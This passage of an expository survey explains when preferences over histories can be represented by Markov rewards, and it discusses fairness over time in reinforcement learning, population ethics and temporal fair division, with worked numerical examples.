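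$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

Their *Markov Reward Theorem* states that preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal indifference if and only if there is a Markov reward $r$ with $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)u(h)$. The main step of the proof sets $B$ to the empty history, whose utility is zero. The difference equation then becomes $u(t \cdot A) = u(t) + \gamma(t)u(A)$, so the reward for a step is the utility of that step alone. A computer-checked version exists in the proof language Lean.

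Setting $\gamma(t)$ to 1 everywhere gives additivity, and allowing any positive number gives memorylessness. A value of 0 makes everything after $t$ irrelevant, as at the end of a game. Unlike Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, Bowling and colleagues do not assume that the agent can observe a state sufficient for prediction, so their theorem also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings.

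The preferences of the parent who wants the children to take turns fail the test. For a single outing, taking Ada scores 8 and taking Ben scores 7, a difference of 1. After an outing with Ada, taking her again scores 13 and taking Ben scores 15, a difference of −2. The multiplier for Ada's first outing would therefore have to be −2, which neither theorem allows. No Markov reward can represent these preferences unless the description of each step includes who went out the day before.

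### Plans that no Markov reward can single out

A designer may care only about which policies an agent follows, without having preferences over every history. A single policy is easy to express as a reward. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give +1 for each act that follows it and −1 for any other act. Expressing a set of acceptable policies is harder. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask when a Markov reward can make every policy in a chosen set optimal and all others worse.

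Abel and colleagues' main example requires an agent to take different acts in two states, without specifying which act belongs in which state. The parent's problem has the same form if Ada–Ben and Ben–Ada are acceptable but Ada–Ada and Ben–Ben are not. Suppose each day has a fixed reward for taking each child. The totals for Ada–Ben and Ben–Ada then add up to the same sum as the totals for Ada–Ada and Ben–Ben, because each pair of plans contains the same four rewards. The two acceptable plans therefore cannot both have higher totals than both unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues also mention the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid. Any of the four directions is acceptable, but no Markov reward makes those four policies better than every policy that mixes directions.

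In small simulated environments, most with four states and three actions, Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Given a description of a finite environment, an efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward or show that none exists. But a task that has a suitable reward in each of two environments may have no single reward that works in both.

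Using more than one reward makes it possible to express more preferences. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that multidimensional rewards can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. In the weekend example, one could count Ada's and Ben's outings separately and accept only plans that give each child at least one. The two counts are Markov rewards, although the requirement that combines them is not a sum.

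### Tasks with several objectives, risk or unused options

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies correctly, including bad ones. They argue that this stricter standard is more useful because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment and must be able to choose well among the rest.

For tasks with several objectives, they prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the ranking corresponds to a fixed weighted sum of the objectives. This resembles the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that, under certain assumptions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Their result rules out, apart from degenerate cases, rules that maximise the smallest total, give one objective absolute priority over another, or count how many objectives reach a threshold.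 For example, if an agent can give one unit to either of two people at each step and wants to maximise the smaller total, the right choice may depend on who has received less so far.

Some rules with several objectives violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms themselves. Bowling and colleagues show this for an agent that maximises one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit. Suppose the average safety score must be at least 0, and consider three options:

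- **A** pays 4 and has a safety score of 0.
- **B** pays 10 and has a safety score of −1.
- **C** pays 0 and has a safety score of 1.

The agent prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. If we mix each equally with C, both mixtures are within the limit, and the agent prefers the one with B because it yields 5 on average, while the one with A yields 2. This reversal violates independence.

Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. An agent might prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often represent this with a utility function that rises more slowly as the total grows. Skalse and Abate show that if the discount factor is fixed and at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can reproduce such a transformation of the total across all possible runs. It can only change the zero point and unit. The halving example above is a risk-averse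 utility function of this kind, but it has Markov rewards because its multiplier can vary from step to step. There are also exceptions in particular environments, such as a tree whose end states bring no reward of their own. Only one path leads to each end state, so a second reward function can make up the difference there.

Bowling and colleagues give an example with a penalty for variance, a measure of how widely the total spreads around its average. The agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses to receive a further 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first result always gives a total of 1. If the agent subtracts more than twice the variance from the average, the second plan is better, but the agent must remember the first result to follow it. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to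 temporal indifference and suggest adding the missing information to the state. But a variance penalty also violates independence. With a penalty of three times the variance, a certain 1 is better than a certain 0, but an even chance of 1 or 0 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than a certain 0.

Skalse and Abate also introduce *modal* tasks, in which the agent's score depends on what it could have done. For example, an agent may be instructed to always be *able* to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. For any one known environment, a designer can list the states from which return is possible and write an ordinary reward. But no single reward works in every environment unless the task's reference to possibilities makes no real difference. Many ethical requirements have this form. One is to leave others free to refuse, which a person can violate even if nobody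 tries to refuse.

### People who discount the future differently

Pitis shows that combining memoryless values can also produce a history-dependent value. In his example, a person chooses between work and play at every step. Play gives a reward of 0.5 each time and has a discount factor of 0.5, while work gives 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives the following values.

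| Plan | Combined value at the start |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The person plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day, by the same calculation, playing once before working is again the best plan. If this repeats forever, the person always plays, which is the worst plan in the table.

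The same difficulty arises when an agent serves two people who discount the future at different rates. Pitis assumes that the combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, and that they are indifferent whenever everyone is. He also requires that the method work for all individual preferences and give everyone some influence. He proves that no memoryless way of combining the preferences meets all these conditions. If the first person is indifferent between two plans but the second is not, the combined ranking of those plans depends only on the second person, so it must discount at the second person's rate. By the same argument with the roles reversed, it must also discount at the first person's rate, which is possible only if the two rates are equal.

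Letting the weights depend on the past solves this. After one step of play, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. Working from then on is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68. The person therefore keeps to the original plan.

This restores dynamic consistency, but the initial preferences then determine all later choices. After ten steps, play has less than 0.3% of its original weight relative to work, however much the person would enjoy it by then. When the steps represent generations, the first generation decides for all the others. Pitis considers this a strong case against relying on dynamic consistency over long periods, and proposes letting the influence of past preferences fade.

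### Newer work on the axioms

Research from 2025 and 2026 does not overturn these theorems and mostly explores what happens when their assumptions change. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for decision processes with lexicographic preferences, in which one objective takes absolute priority over another. Someone who would not accept any increase in the risk of death for any amount of comfort has such preferences, which violate continuity. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence only to chance events in the environment, which makes expected utility compatible with bonuses that reward an agent for keeping its choices random.

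*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows that, for preferences that satisfy the first four axioms, the fifth axiom, temporal indifference, holds exactly when the utility function is indifferent to the discount factor, so that multiplying all returns by that factor does not change their ranking. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the grammar of a language and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different reward functions have the same meaning if they express the same preferences. Abel and Ho regard the existing ways of connecting rewards with preferences as only a small part of what is possible.

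### Whether ethical values should be memoryless

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh support memorylessness by analogy with prediction. If the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, they find it reasonable to assume that it also contains everything relevant to comparing possible futures. But prediction and evaluation can require different states, as Haskell points out, so memorylessness in ethics needs a separate argument.

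One such argument comes from population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. Average utilitarianism evaluates a population by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Suppose ten people have lived so far, with an average welfare of 4, and a couple could have a child with a welfare of 6. The child would raise the average to about 4.2. If historians then discovered that the average was actually 8, the same child would lower it to about 7.8. Whether it is good to have the child would therefore depend on research into the distant past. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, credit this objection to Jeff McMahan, who raised it in 1981. Derek Parfit's 1984 version used the ancient Egyptians as its example, and philosophers now call it the Egyptology objection.

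Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, turn a similar idea into an axiom, *independence of the utilities of the dead*. It requires that the ranking of the remaining options not depend on how well the lives of people already dead went. They use this axiom to characterise critical-level generalised utilitarianism, a family of rules in which each life adds $g(w) - g(c)$ to the total, where $w$ is its lifetime welfare, $c$ is a fixed critical level and $g$ is an increasing function. The dead add the same amount to every option, so their welfare cancels out when options are compared.

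This axiom is weaker than memorylessness because it allows the pasts of people who are still alive to matter. In the working-paper version, Blackorby and colleagues conclude that a principle must give history some weight to be ethically acceptable. For example, let $g$ be the square root, which gives priority to people with worse lives. A doctor can add 7 units of welfare to Carla's life or 9 to Dev's. If Carla has had 9 units of welfare so far and Dev has had 25, helping Carla adds 1 to the total and helping Dev adds 0.83. If their pasts were swapped, helping Carla would add 0.66 and helping Dev 1.24. The better choice changes even if both patients have the same medical condition today.

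Defenders of averaging have tried to limit how far back in time the average extends. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, takes the average lifetime welfare of the people born in each period and adds up these averages, so the ancient Egyptians do not affect the value of a child born today. Tarsney and colleagues reply that the Egyptians would still affect the value of a child born in Mesoamerica in the same period as them, whose parents could not have known that Egypt existed.

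They also show that Grill's rule can favour an outcome that is worse for everyone. Suppose two people with welfare 21 and 31 are born in the first period and one with welfare 11 in the second. The averages are 26 and 11, for a total of 37. If everyone's welfare falls by 1 and the person who had 21 is born in the second period instead, the averages become 30 and 15, for a total of 45.

Averaging and adding lead to more similar decisions in a large enough world. Tarsney and Thomas's *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* shows that average utilitarianism converges to critical-level utilitarianism when most of the population is unaffected by the choice. For instance, if a million unaffected people average 5, adding ten people at 6 raises the average about twice as much as adding one person at 10. Summing each new life's excess over 5 gives the same ratio. The ranking is then approximately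 additive, but the original objection remains. The critical level is the average of the unaffected people, so a discovery about their welfare would still change which lives are worth adding.

Tarsney and colleagues leave open some ways for one person's welfare to affect the value of another's, despite the Egyptology objection. Their example is an egalitarian who objects to inequality only between people with a morally significant relationship, such as members of the same political community. Whether such inequality matters may be debatable, but the view is not absurd in the way that consulting Egyptologists about having a baby is. The objection therefore gives no reason to ignore the past when the people involved have such a relationship. Ada's outing on Saturday is relevant to Ben's claim on Sunday because the same parent is dividing the weekend between them.

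## Fairness across time

A planner who repeatedly divides goods between the same people can hardly be fair without knowing what each has already received. Suppose the planner has one good to give each day, either to Ann, who gets 3 units of benefit from it, or to Ben, who gets 2. To give some priority to whoever has less, the planner maximises the sum of the square roots of their total benefits. If day two is considered alone, Ann should get the good, because √3 is about 1.73 and √2 is about 1.41. Over both days, however, the sum is highest if each person gets one good.

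| Who gets the goods | Ann's total | Ben's total | Sum of square roots | Plain sum | Smaller total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann twice | 6 | 0 | 2.45 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| One each | 3 | 2 | 3.15 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Ben twice | 0 | 4 | 2.00 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The second good should therefore go to whichever of Ann and Ben did not get the first, even though the supplies and the people are the same either way.

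A planner who controls both days can avoid the problem by deciding in advance to give the first good to Ben and the second to Ann. This no longer works if chance decides who gets the first good. Suppose only one of them is at home on day one, each with probability one half, and gets the good automatically. Always giving the second good to Ann then yields 2.80 on average, and always giving it to Ben yields 2.57. A planner who remembers day one can give the second good to the other person and get 3.15 every time.

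The last four columns of the table are *welfare functions*, formulas that turn the amounts several people receive into one number. The smaller total is the Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, and the product is Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash. The planner can ignore the past only when using the plain sum, because a good always adds 3 if Ann gets it and 2 if Ben does. But the plain sum is also the same however a given total benefit is divided between them.

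### When to judge fairness

A fair final result can follow a long period of unfairness. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with 80,000 vaccine doses for countries A and B. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to A for two months, then the same to B. Another sends 10,000 doses to each country every month. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but the first leaves B's population unprotected for longer. The table adds two other schedules.

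| Monthly shipments | A's lead over B after each month (thousands of doses) |
|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 20, 40, 20, 0 |
| A, B, A, B | 20, 0, 20, 0 |
| A, B, B, A | 20, 0, −20, 0 |
| Half to each country | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

To compare such schedules, Alamdari and colleagues use a *status function* $U$, which lists how well each person or country has done in the history so far. Let $\tau_t$ be the history up to step $t$, and let $T$ be the last step. They define four kinds of fairness:

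- *Long-term fairness* is $W(U(\tau_T))$, where $W$ is a welfare function or another measure of fairness. It depends only on the status at the end.
- *Periodic fairness* combines the statuses at regular intervals, $U(\tau_p), U(\tau_{2p})$ and so on, into one score.
- *Anytime fairness* is periodic fairness with an interval of one step.
- *Bounded fairness* combines the statuses at moments that depend on the history, such as each time another million doses have been delivered.

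All four schedules are equally fair in the long term. When fairness is checked every two months, only the first schedule is unfair, and when it is checked monthly, only the last shows no inequality. Under the schedule A, B, B, A, B's lead in the third month may or may not make up for A's lead in the first. A single fairness score for each month would not show who was ahead. Alamdari and colleagues therefore let the overall score depend on the full list of statuses, so that a designer can let opposite leads cancel out.

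One real case is COVAX, the international COVID-19 vaccine programme, which aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate. Its allocation algorithm took past deliveries into account.

The fairness score of a plan is the average score of the histories it may produce. This score can differ from the fairness of the average totals, and a plan does not score higher merely because it uses a fair lottery.

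### How much a fair planner has to remember

Adding Ann's and Ben's running totals to the state restores optimal substructure. Alamdari and colleagues ask when a *finite* memory is enough. Such a memory has a fixed number of possible contents and a fixed rule for updating them at each step. They prove that the present state and a finite memory can determine everyone's status if and only if the status function is *value-regular*. This means that the function takes finitely many values and that, for each value, a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise the histories that produce it by reading them one step at a time.

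To prove that value-regularity is sufficient, they run one such machine for each value and use the machines' combined internal states as the memory. After any history, exactly one machine reports a match. Value-regularity is also necessary, because the present state and a finite memory together form such a machine.

For example, who received the last good is value-regular, and so is whether everyone has received at least one. Running totals over an unlimited period are not, because they can take infinitely many values. A feature with only finitely many values can also fail to be value-regular. Whether Ann and Ben have received equally many goods has only two possible answers, but it cannot be determined after every possible history with a finite memory, because the difference between their totals can become arbitrarily large.

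The theorem concerns the memory needed to compute people's status, but a good plan may need less. Over five days, the best division gives Ann three goods and Ben two, for a value of √9 + √4 = 5. A planner who repeats the sequence Ann, Ben, Ann, Ben, Ann forever achieves the best possible value at the end of every cycle. The planner has to remember only the position in the cycle, even though the totals keep growing. But if Ben is sometimes away, the planner also has to know how many turns he has missed.

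### Learning from memories that never occurred

A larger memory slows reinforcement learning because the algorithm has to learn what to do for every combination of state and memory. Alamdari and colleagues reduce this slowdown with FairQCM (fair Q-learning with counterfactual memories). Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state from experience.

Suppose a server gives a doughnut to the first of three customers, who have had 2, 1 and 0 doughnuts so far. Because the designer has specified how the memory of these counts changes and how the reward depends on it, FairQCM can also calculate what would have followed if the counts had been 5, 1 and 3, and learn from that case too. It has to choose these alternative memories before it observes the outcome. If it added them only after winning a lottery, for instance, it would overestimate the chance of winning. Under standard conditions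 on exploration and learning rates, the basic version of FairQCM converges to the optimal values with probability one.

Alamdari and colleagues tested a neural-network version in a simulated shop that bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8, and a doughnut for an absent customer goes to waste. The reward at each step is zero if the doughnut is wasted, and otherwise it is the sum of $\log(u_i + 1)$ over the customers, where $u_i$ is the number of doughnuts customer $i$ has had so far.

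They compared FairQCM with four other learners. One stored all the counts, another stored only how far each customer was ahead of the one with the fewest, and a third reset the counts to zero whenever they were equal. The fourth was a recurrent network, which learned its own summary of the past. In ten runs of 1,000 episodes, FairQCM achieved the highest accumulated Nash welfare, while the recurrent network adapted faster to avoid waste. FairQCM stored the same counts as the first learner, so its advantage did not come from a better memory. It trained on batches of 2,048 experiences instead of 64, so it learned more from each doughnut, though not necessarily more per unit of computing time.

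In the second simulation, a bank grants one loan at each of 40 steps, choosing among four borrowers, two in each of two groups. A borrower's credit score is the probability of repayment and starts at 0.5 in group A and 0.9 in group B. Repayment raises the score by 0.1 and default lowers it by 0.1, within fixed limits. The fairness score falls as the difference between the numbers of loans the two groups have received so far grows, and the bank incurs a large penalty if its final profit margin is below 10%. FairQCM stored only this difference, since the fairness score depends on nothing else. It again achieved the best fairness score, and all the methods met the profit target.

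But a loan count doesn't measure how the loans affect borrowers. A member of group A whose score has fallen below 0.5 is more likely to default on the next loan than to repay it. Another loan will probably lower the score further, even if it makes the numbers of loans more equal.

### Letting the past fade

Running totals cause more trouble in longer tasks. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) shows how quickly the number of possible memories grows under *perfect recall*, which keeps every past benefit at full weight. Suppose two people can each receive up to 1 unit per step and the planner records their totals to the nearest tenth. After 100 steps, each total has about 1,000 possible values, so there are about a million combinations of the two totals. After 10,000 steps, there are about ten billion. If the planner records averages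 instead, the numbers stay small, but updating an average requires knowing how many steps have passed, and that count also grows without limit.

Kumar and Yeoh propose a memory in which older benefits count for less:

$$Z_t = \gamma Z_{t-1} + u_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the benefit a person receives at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that applies to the past instead of the future. A benefit received $k$ steps ago has a weight of $\gamma^k$. If no single benefit exceeds $u_{\max}$, then

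$$Z_t \le u_{\max}(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{u_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and benefits of at most 1, the remembered total stays at or below 100 however long the task lasts, and a benefit loses half its weight in about 69 steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 10 and the half-life is under 7 steps. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 ignores the past, and setting it to 1 keeps every past benefit at full weight. A discounted total can still take infinitely many values below its limit, so the planner must round it to keep the memory finite.

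To test this approach, Kumar and Yeoh simulated ten people who share two goods at each step. Most people's benefit from a good varied randomly between 0 and 1, but for two advantaged people it was always between 0.8 and 1. The learning algorithm was rewarded mostly for improving a welfare function, either the smallest total or Nash welfare, with a small weight on immediate benefit. Kumar and Yeoh trained it for a million steps with each of several discount factors, in episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps, and repeated each test ten times. They measured inequality in the *undiscounted* totals.

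Without memory, the algorithm consistently favoured the two advantaged people. Perfect recall worked well in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than having no memory. Discounted memories led to fair policies even in the longest episodes. A discount factor of 0.9 was enough when the measure of welfare was Nash welfare, but 0.99 was needed when it was the smallest total. Kumar and Yeoh attribute the difference to the sparser feedback from the smallest total, which gives no reward for helping anyone except the worst-off person.

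These results show that perfect recall makes learning hard, not that a planner cannot use it. A million steps contain 10,000 episodes of 100 steps but only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps, and Kumar and Yeoh accept that perfect recall should succeed with enough training. The totals are easy to store, since a number with 100,000 possible values needs only 17 bits. A planner that aims to raise the smallest total can store only the gaps between people's totals, because adding the same amount to every total does not change which choice is best. As long as the plan keeps those gaps small, the planner needs little memory and loses no information about inequality.

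### Whether old inequalities should count for less

Kumar and Yeoh measured undiscounted totals, so discounting in their tests was a means to ordinary equality. But they also suggest that it matches human judgements of fairness, because people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more easily. In their example, Alice receives everything for ten steps while she is alone, and then Bob joins. Under perfect recall, Bob then gets the goods until he has caught up. They think this might be unfair to Alice, because Bob was not there when she received hers.

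Suppose that each step brings one good worth 1 and that the planner maximises the smaller total. Under perfect recall, Bob receives the next ten goods. With $\gamma = 0.9$, Alice's remembered total is 6.5 when Bob arrives, so he receives five goods before she gets another. They then alternate, and Alice stays five or six goods ahead permanently.

Five goods seems hard to justify. If Alice owes Bob nothing for the time before he arrived, they should start taking turns immediately. A planner can achieve this without discounting by setting both totals to zero when Bob arrives. If Bob had been there all along and someone had unfairly passed him over, he would have a claim to all ten goods. The discounted totals are the same in both cases, so Bob receives five goods either way. His claim depends on why he received nothing, but the totals reflect only how much he received and how long ago.

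Discounting can also treat people unequally when their totals are equal. If Alice receives the first ten goods and Bob the next ten, their totals are equal, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ their remembered totals are 2.3 and 6.5, so Alice also receives the next four goods. Discounting is a reasonable approximation to equal totals when frequent correction keeps all the gaps recent and small. Otherwise it replaces equal totals with an ideal that gives more weight to how people have fared recently.

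### Equal lives or equal periods

Philosophers disagree about whether equal lifetime totals are the right ideal. Temkin (2001), in *Inequality*, imagines that God has two equally deserving servants, Job1 and Job2. For forty years Job1 enjoys every blessing while Job2 lives in misery, and for the next forty years they change places. Their lives as wholes are equally good, but Temkin does not think this answers Job2's complaint. He makes the same point about a caste system in which everyone spends time in each caste.

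*Equality of when?* (Galanis and Veneziani, 2017) distinguishes three views of what egalitarians should compare. *Complete lives egalitarianism* compares lifetime totals. *Simultaneous segments egalitarianism* compares how people fare at the same time, and *corresponding segments egalitarianism* compares how they fare at the same stage of life, such as one person's old age with another's.

They give an example of two people who each live for four periods, one with welfare of 10, 10, 0, 0 and the other with 0, 0, 10, 10. Under complete lives egalitarianism, there is no inequality between them. But judging each period separately and adding up the gaps gives a total of 40, which is oddly the same as if one person had 10 in every period and the other had 0. Temkin concludes that each view is plausible in some cases and implausible in others, so he keeps equality between whole lives as one concern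 among several.

The three views require different records of the past. Complete lives egalitarianism requires a running total for each person, as in the case of Ann and Ben. Corresponding segments egalitarianism requires a record of how each person fared at each age, so that an old person's youth can be compared with the life of someone who is young today.

A planner can apply the simultaneous segments view without a record of the past. The version McKerlie describes in *Equality and Time* minimises the sum of the inequality at each time. If the state determines how everyone fares in the current period, the inequality in that period is a Markov reward and backward induction works. Because the view counts the inequality at each time separately, it would not compensate anyone for past inequality, as McKerlie points out.

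When each good is used up on the day it arrives, the gap between Ann and Ben that day is 3 if Ann gets it and 2 if Ben does. Minimising the sum of the daily gaps therefore means giving every good to Ben. After ten days he has had 20 units and Ann has had nothing, yet taking turns would have given a larger sum.

An egalitarian could instead consider only what people will receive from now on, but this makes it hard to keep to a plan. Suppose a lifetime has two halves and the blessings are worth 10 units in each. If Job1 is due to have them in the first half and Job2 in the second, each can expect 10 units at the start, so the plan looks fair. Halfway through, Job2 has 10 units still to come and Job1 has none. Equality of future welfare now favours splitting those 10 units equally, which would leave Job1 with 15 units over his whole life and Job2 with 5.

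Kappel (1997), in *Equality, Priority, and Time*, similarly warns that a forward-looking *priority view* may be hard to implement because "it gives us new aims all the time". On the priority view, benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Kappel still thinks that cases like Job's support priority rather than equality. On his account, the reason to help Job2 during his years of misery is that he is badly off, not that Job1 is better off at the time.

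In *Non-Egalitarianism*, Huemer (2003) divides lives into periods to argue against egalitarianism altogether. One of his principles is that how evenly welfare is spread over the periods of a single life does not affect value. With Galanis and Veneziani's numbers, this implies that changing places is as good as both people having 5 in every period. But changing places also looks as good as permanent inequality, since in both cases one person has 10 and the other has 0 in every period. It would follow that permanent inequality is as good as equality.

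Huemer's argument works only if the value of a whole life is the sum of the values of its periods, each judged without regard to the others. Someone who cares about complete lives can reject this assumption, because to them it matters whether the person who has 10 now is the one who had 10 before. The argument depends on the past making no difference, so it is not a neutral test of history-dependent fairness.

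Galanis and Veneziani distinguish between measuring existing inequality and choosing a distribution to aim for. They accept that no single view is satisfactory for measurement, but they recommend equality between corresponding stages of life as the target. In their model of overlapping generations, making the worst-off person as well off as possible equalises whole lives and corresponding stages of life, but not the young and the old who are alive at the same time.

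### Goods that arrive on different days

Researchers in *temporal fair division* study whether a planner can satisfy several of these standards at once. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2024), in *Temporal Fair Division*, consider indivisible goods that arrive over several days, and assume the planner knows in advance which goods will arrive and how much each person values them. An allocation can be fair on each day separately, fair overall, or fair *up to each day*, meaning that everything allocated by the end of each day is fairly divided. This last standard is a form of anytime fairness and implies fairness overall.

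Since a single good has to go to someone, the usual standard is *envy-freeness up to one good*. It allows Ann to prefer Ben's goods to hers as long as removing some one good from his would end that preference. Cookson and colleagues prove that, with two people, there is always an allocation that meets this standard both for each day's goods alone and for all the goods allocated up to that day.

Their method tracks who is envious and gives that person their preferred share of the next day's goods. If both people end up envying each other, it swaps their shares from every day since the last time neither was envious. Suppose one good arrives on each of two days. Ann values the goods at 1 and 4, and Ben values them at 3 and 1. The method tentatively gives the first good to Ann, which makes Ben envious, and then gives the second to Ben. Each now prefers the other's good, so the method swaps them,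 and neither is envious.

The exchange takes place on paper, before anyone receives anything, so the right choice for the first day depends on what will arrive later, just as later choices depend on the first day's. According to *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Structured Constraints* (2026), He et al. (2019) showed that a planner who does not know the future cannot always maintain envy-freeness up to one good without reallocating past goods.

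Even when the future is known, it can be impossible to keep an allocation envy-free up to one good after every day if there are more than two people, and stricter standards fail even with two. One such standard requires the allocation to remain fair under any values that fit people's rankings of the goods. Suppose two people agree on the values of four goods. Goods worth 4 and 1 arrive on the first day, a good worth 2 on the second, and a good worth 3 on the third.

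On the first day, the strict standard requires the goods worth 4 and 1 to go to different people. On the second day, the goods worth 4 and 2 must belong to different people, so the person with the good worth 1 also gets the one worth 2. After the third day, the two best goods must belong to different people, and so must the two worst. The two worst are the goods worth 2 and 1, which already belong to the same person, so being fair after the first two days makes it impossible to be fair after the third.

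Cookson and colleagues can guarantee fairness on each day and a weaker form of fairness overall, for any number of people. The weaker form means that one more good would give each person at least an equal share of the total value, by their own valuation. They leave open whether envy-freeness up to one good is always possible both on each day and overall.

*Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (Choi, Li and Teh, 2026) extends this research to items that some people want and others want to avoid, such as shifts at work. Even when everyone wants every item, deciding whether an allocation can remain envy-free up to one good is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. The requirement can also conflict with *Pareto optimality*, which means that no other allocation would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The planner then has to give up either some fairness along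 the way or an improvement that would leave nobody worse off.

Choi and colleagues also identify cases where a planner who doesn't know what comes next can still meet both requirements after every arrival. In one, people agree on the relative values of the goods but measure them on different scales, as Ann and Ben do with values of 3 and 2. The planner divides each person's total by that person's scale and gives the next good to whoever has the lower result, so Ann and Ben take turns. After ten days each has had five goods, and the square roots of their totals sum to 7.04. Giving Ann six and Ben four would have raised the sum to 7.07, but Ben would then have envied Ann even with one of her goods removed.

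## Fair chances and keeping to a plan after the draw

When goods keep arriving, a planner can be fair by letting people take turns. This is impossible with a single good and two people who have equal claims to it, so many people would toss a coin. One person still gets the good. The other had a chance of getting it, but the branch in which they win did not occur.

### An objection to adding up utilities

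Suppose Abigail and Benjamin would each get 1 unit of utility from a good that only one of them can have. The economist Diamond (1967) used a case like this in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* to argue against Harsanyi, whose theorem makes a group's utility a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

| Policy | On heads | On tails | Abigail's average | Benjamin's average | Average sum |
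|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss for it | Abigail gets it | Benjamin gets it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always Abigail | Abigail gets it | Abigail gets it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With equal weights, the sum of utilities is 1 whatever happens, so Harsanyi's rule ranks the two policies equally. Diamond thought tossing was better because it gives Benjamin a "fair shake". Mongin and Pivato (2018) note in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* that the economist Robert Strotz had already used closely related examples in 1958 and 1961.

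The preference for tossing violates the independence axiom. If it makes no difference whether Abigail or Benjamin gets the good, the axiom implies that replacing Abigail with Benjamin in half of a lottery makes no difference either. An even chance for each would then be as good as giving the good to Abigail for certain.

The preference also violates a weaker condition, *statewise dominance*, which here requires that two options be equally good if their results are equally good in every state. An outcome in which Abigail gets the good is as good as one in which Benjamin does, so the two policies are equal on heads and on tails. Any rule that evaluates each result separately and then combines the evaluations will rank the policies equally, even if it does not add up utilities. Someone who prefers the toss must value Abigail's win on heads differently depending on who would have won on tails.

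Harsanyi answered in 1975 that a social decision maker should meet the ordinary standards of rationality. The economist Amartya Sen replied that this begs the question, since the example can be used to test what those standards are. Harsanyi also argued that a larger lottery had already taken place. Before anyone knew who would be Abigail and who would be Benjamin, each had an equal chance of being the favoured person, so a coin toss would add nothing. Drawing on a 2010 paper by Grant and colleagues, Mongin and Pivato answer that lotteries over identities need not obey the same axioms as lotteries over outcomes. Harsanyi's argument would also excuse too much, since an official who always hires a cousin could say that anyone might have been born the cousin.

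Egalitarians also face a choice between *ex ante* equality, which concerns the benefits each person can expect before the draw, and *ex post* equality, which scores the distribution after each possible result and then averages the scores. If welfare is measured by the sum of the square roots of the benefits, tossing a coin scores √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41, ex ante, while always choosing Abigail scores 1. Ex post, both score 1.

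The two standards can favour opposite policies. In one of Mongin and Pivato's examples, a coin decides who gets the larger share. One scheme gives the winner 81 and the loser 9, and the other gives them 64 and 25. Each person can expect 45 under the first scheme and 44.5 under the second, so the first is better ex ante. The ex post score adds the square roots of the two shares, which gives 9 + 3 = 12 for the first scheme and 8 + 5 = 13 for the second. A planner who judges ex post can therefore choose a scheme that leaves everyone with worse prospects. Judging ex ante avoids this, but the planner then has to consider heads and tails together.

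### A second toss

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, used an example to examine what happens after a coin toss. A mother has one indivisible treat for her daughter Abigail or her son Benjamin. She does not mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. Before the toss, Benjamin has her confirm in writing that she prefers tossing to giving Abigail the treat. He loses the toss, but as she is about to hand Abigail the treat, he produces the statement and asks her to toss again. She replies, "You had your chance", and refuses.

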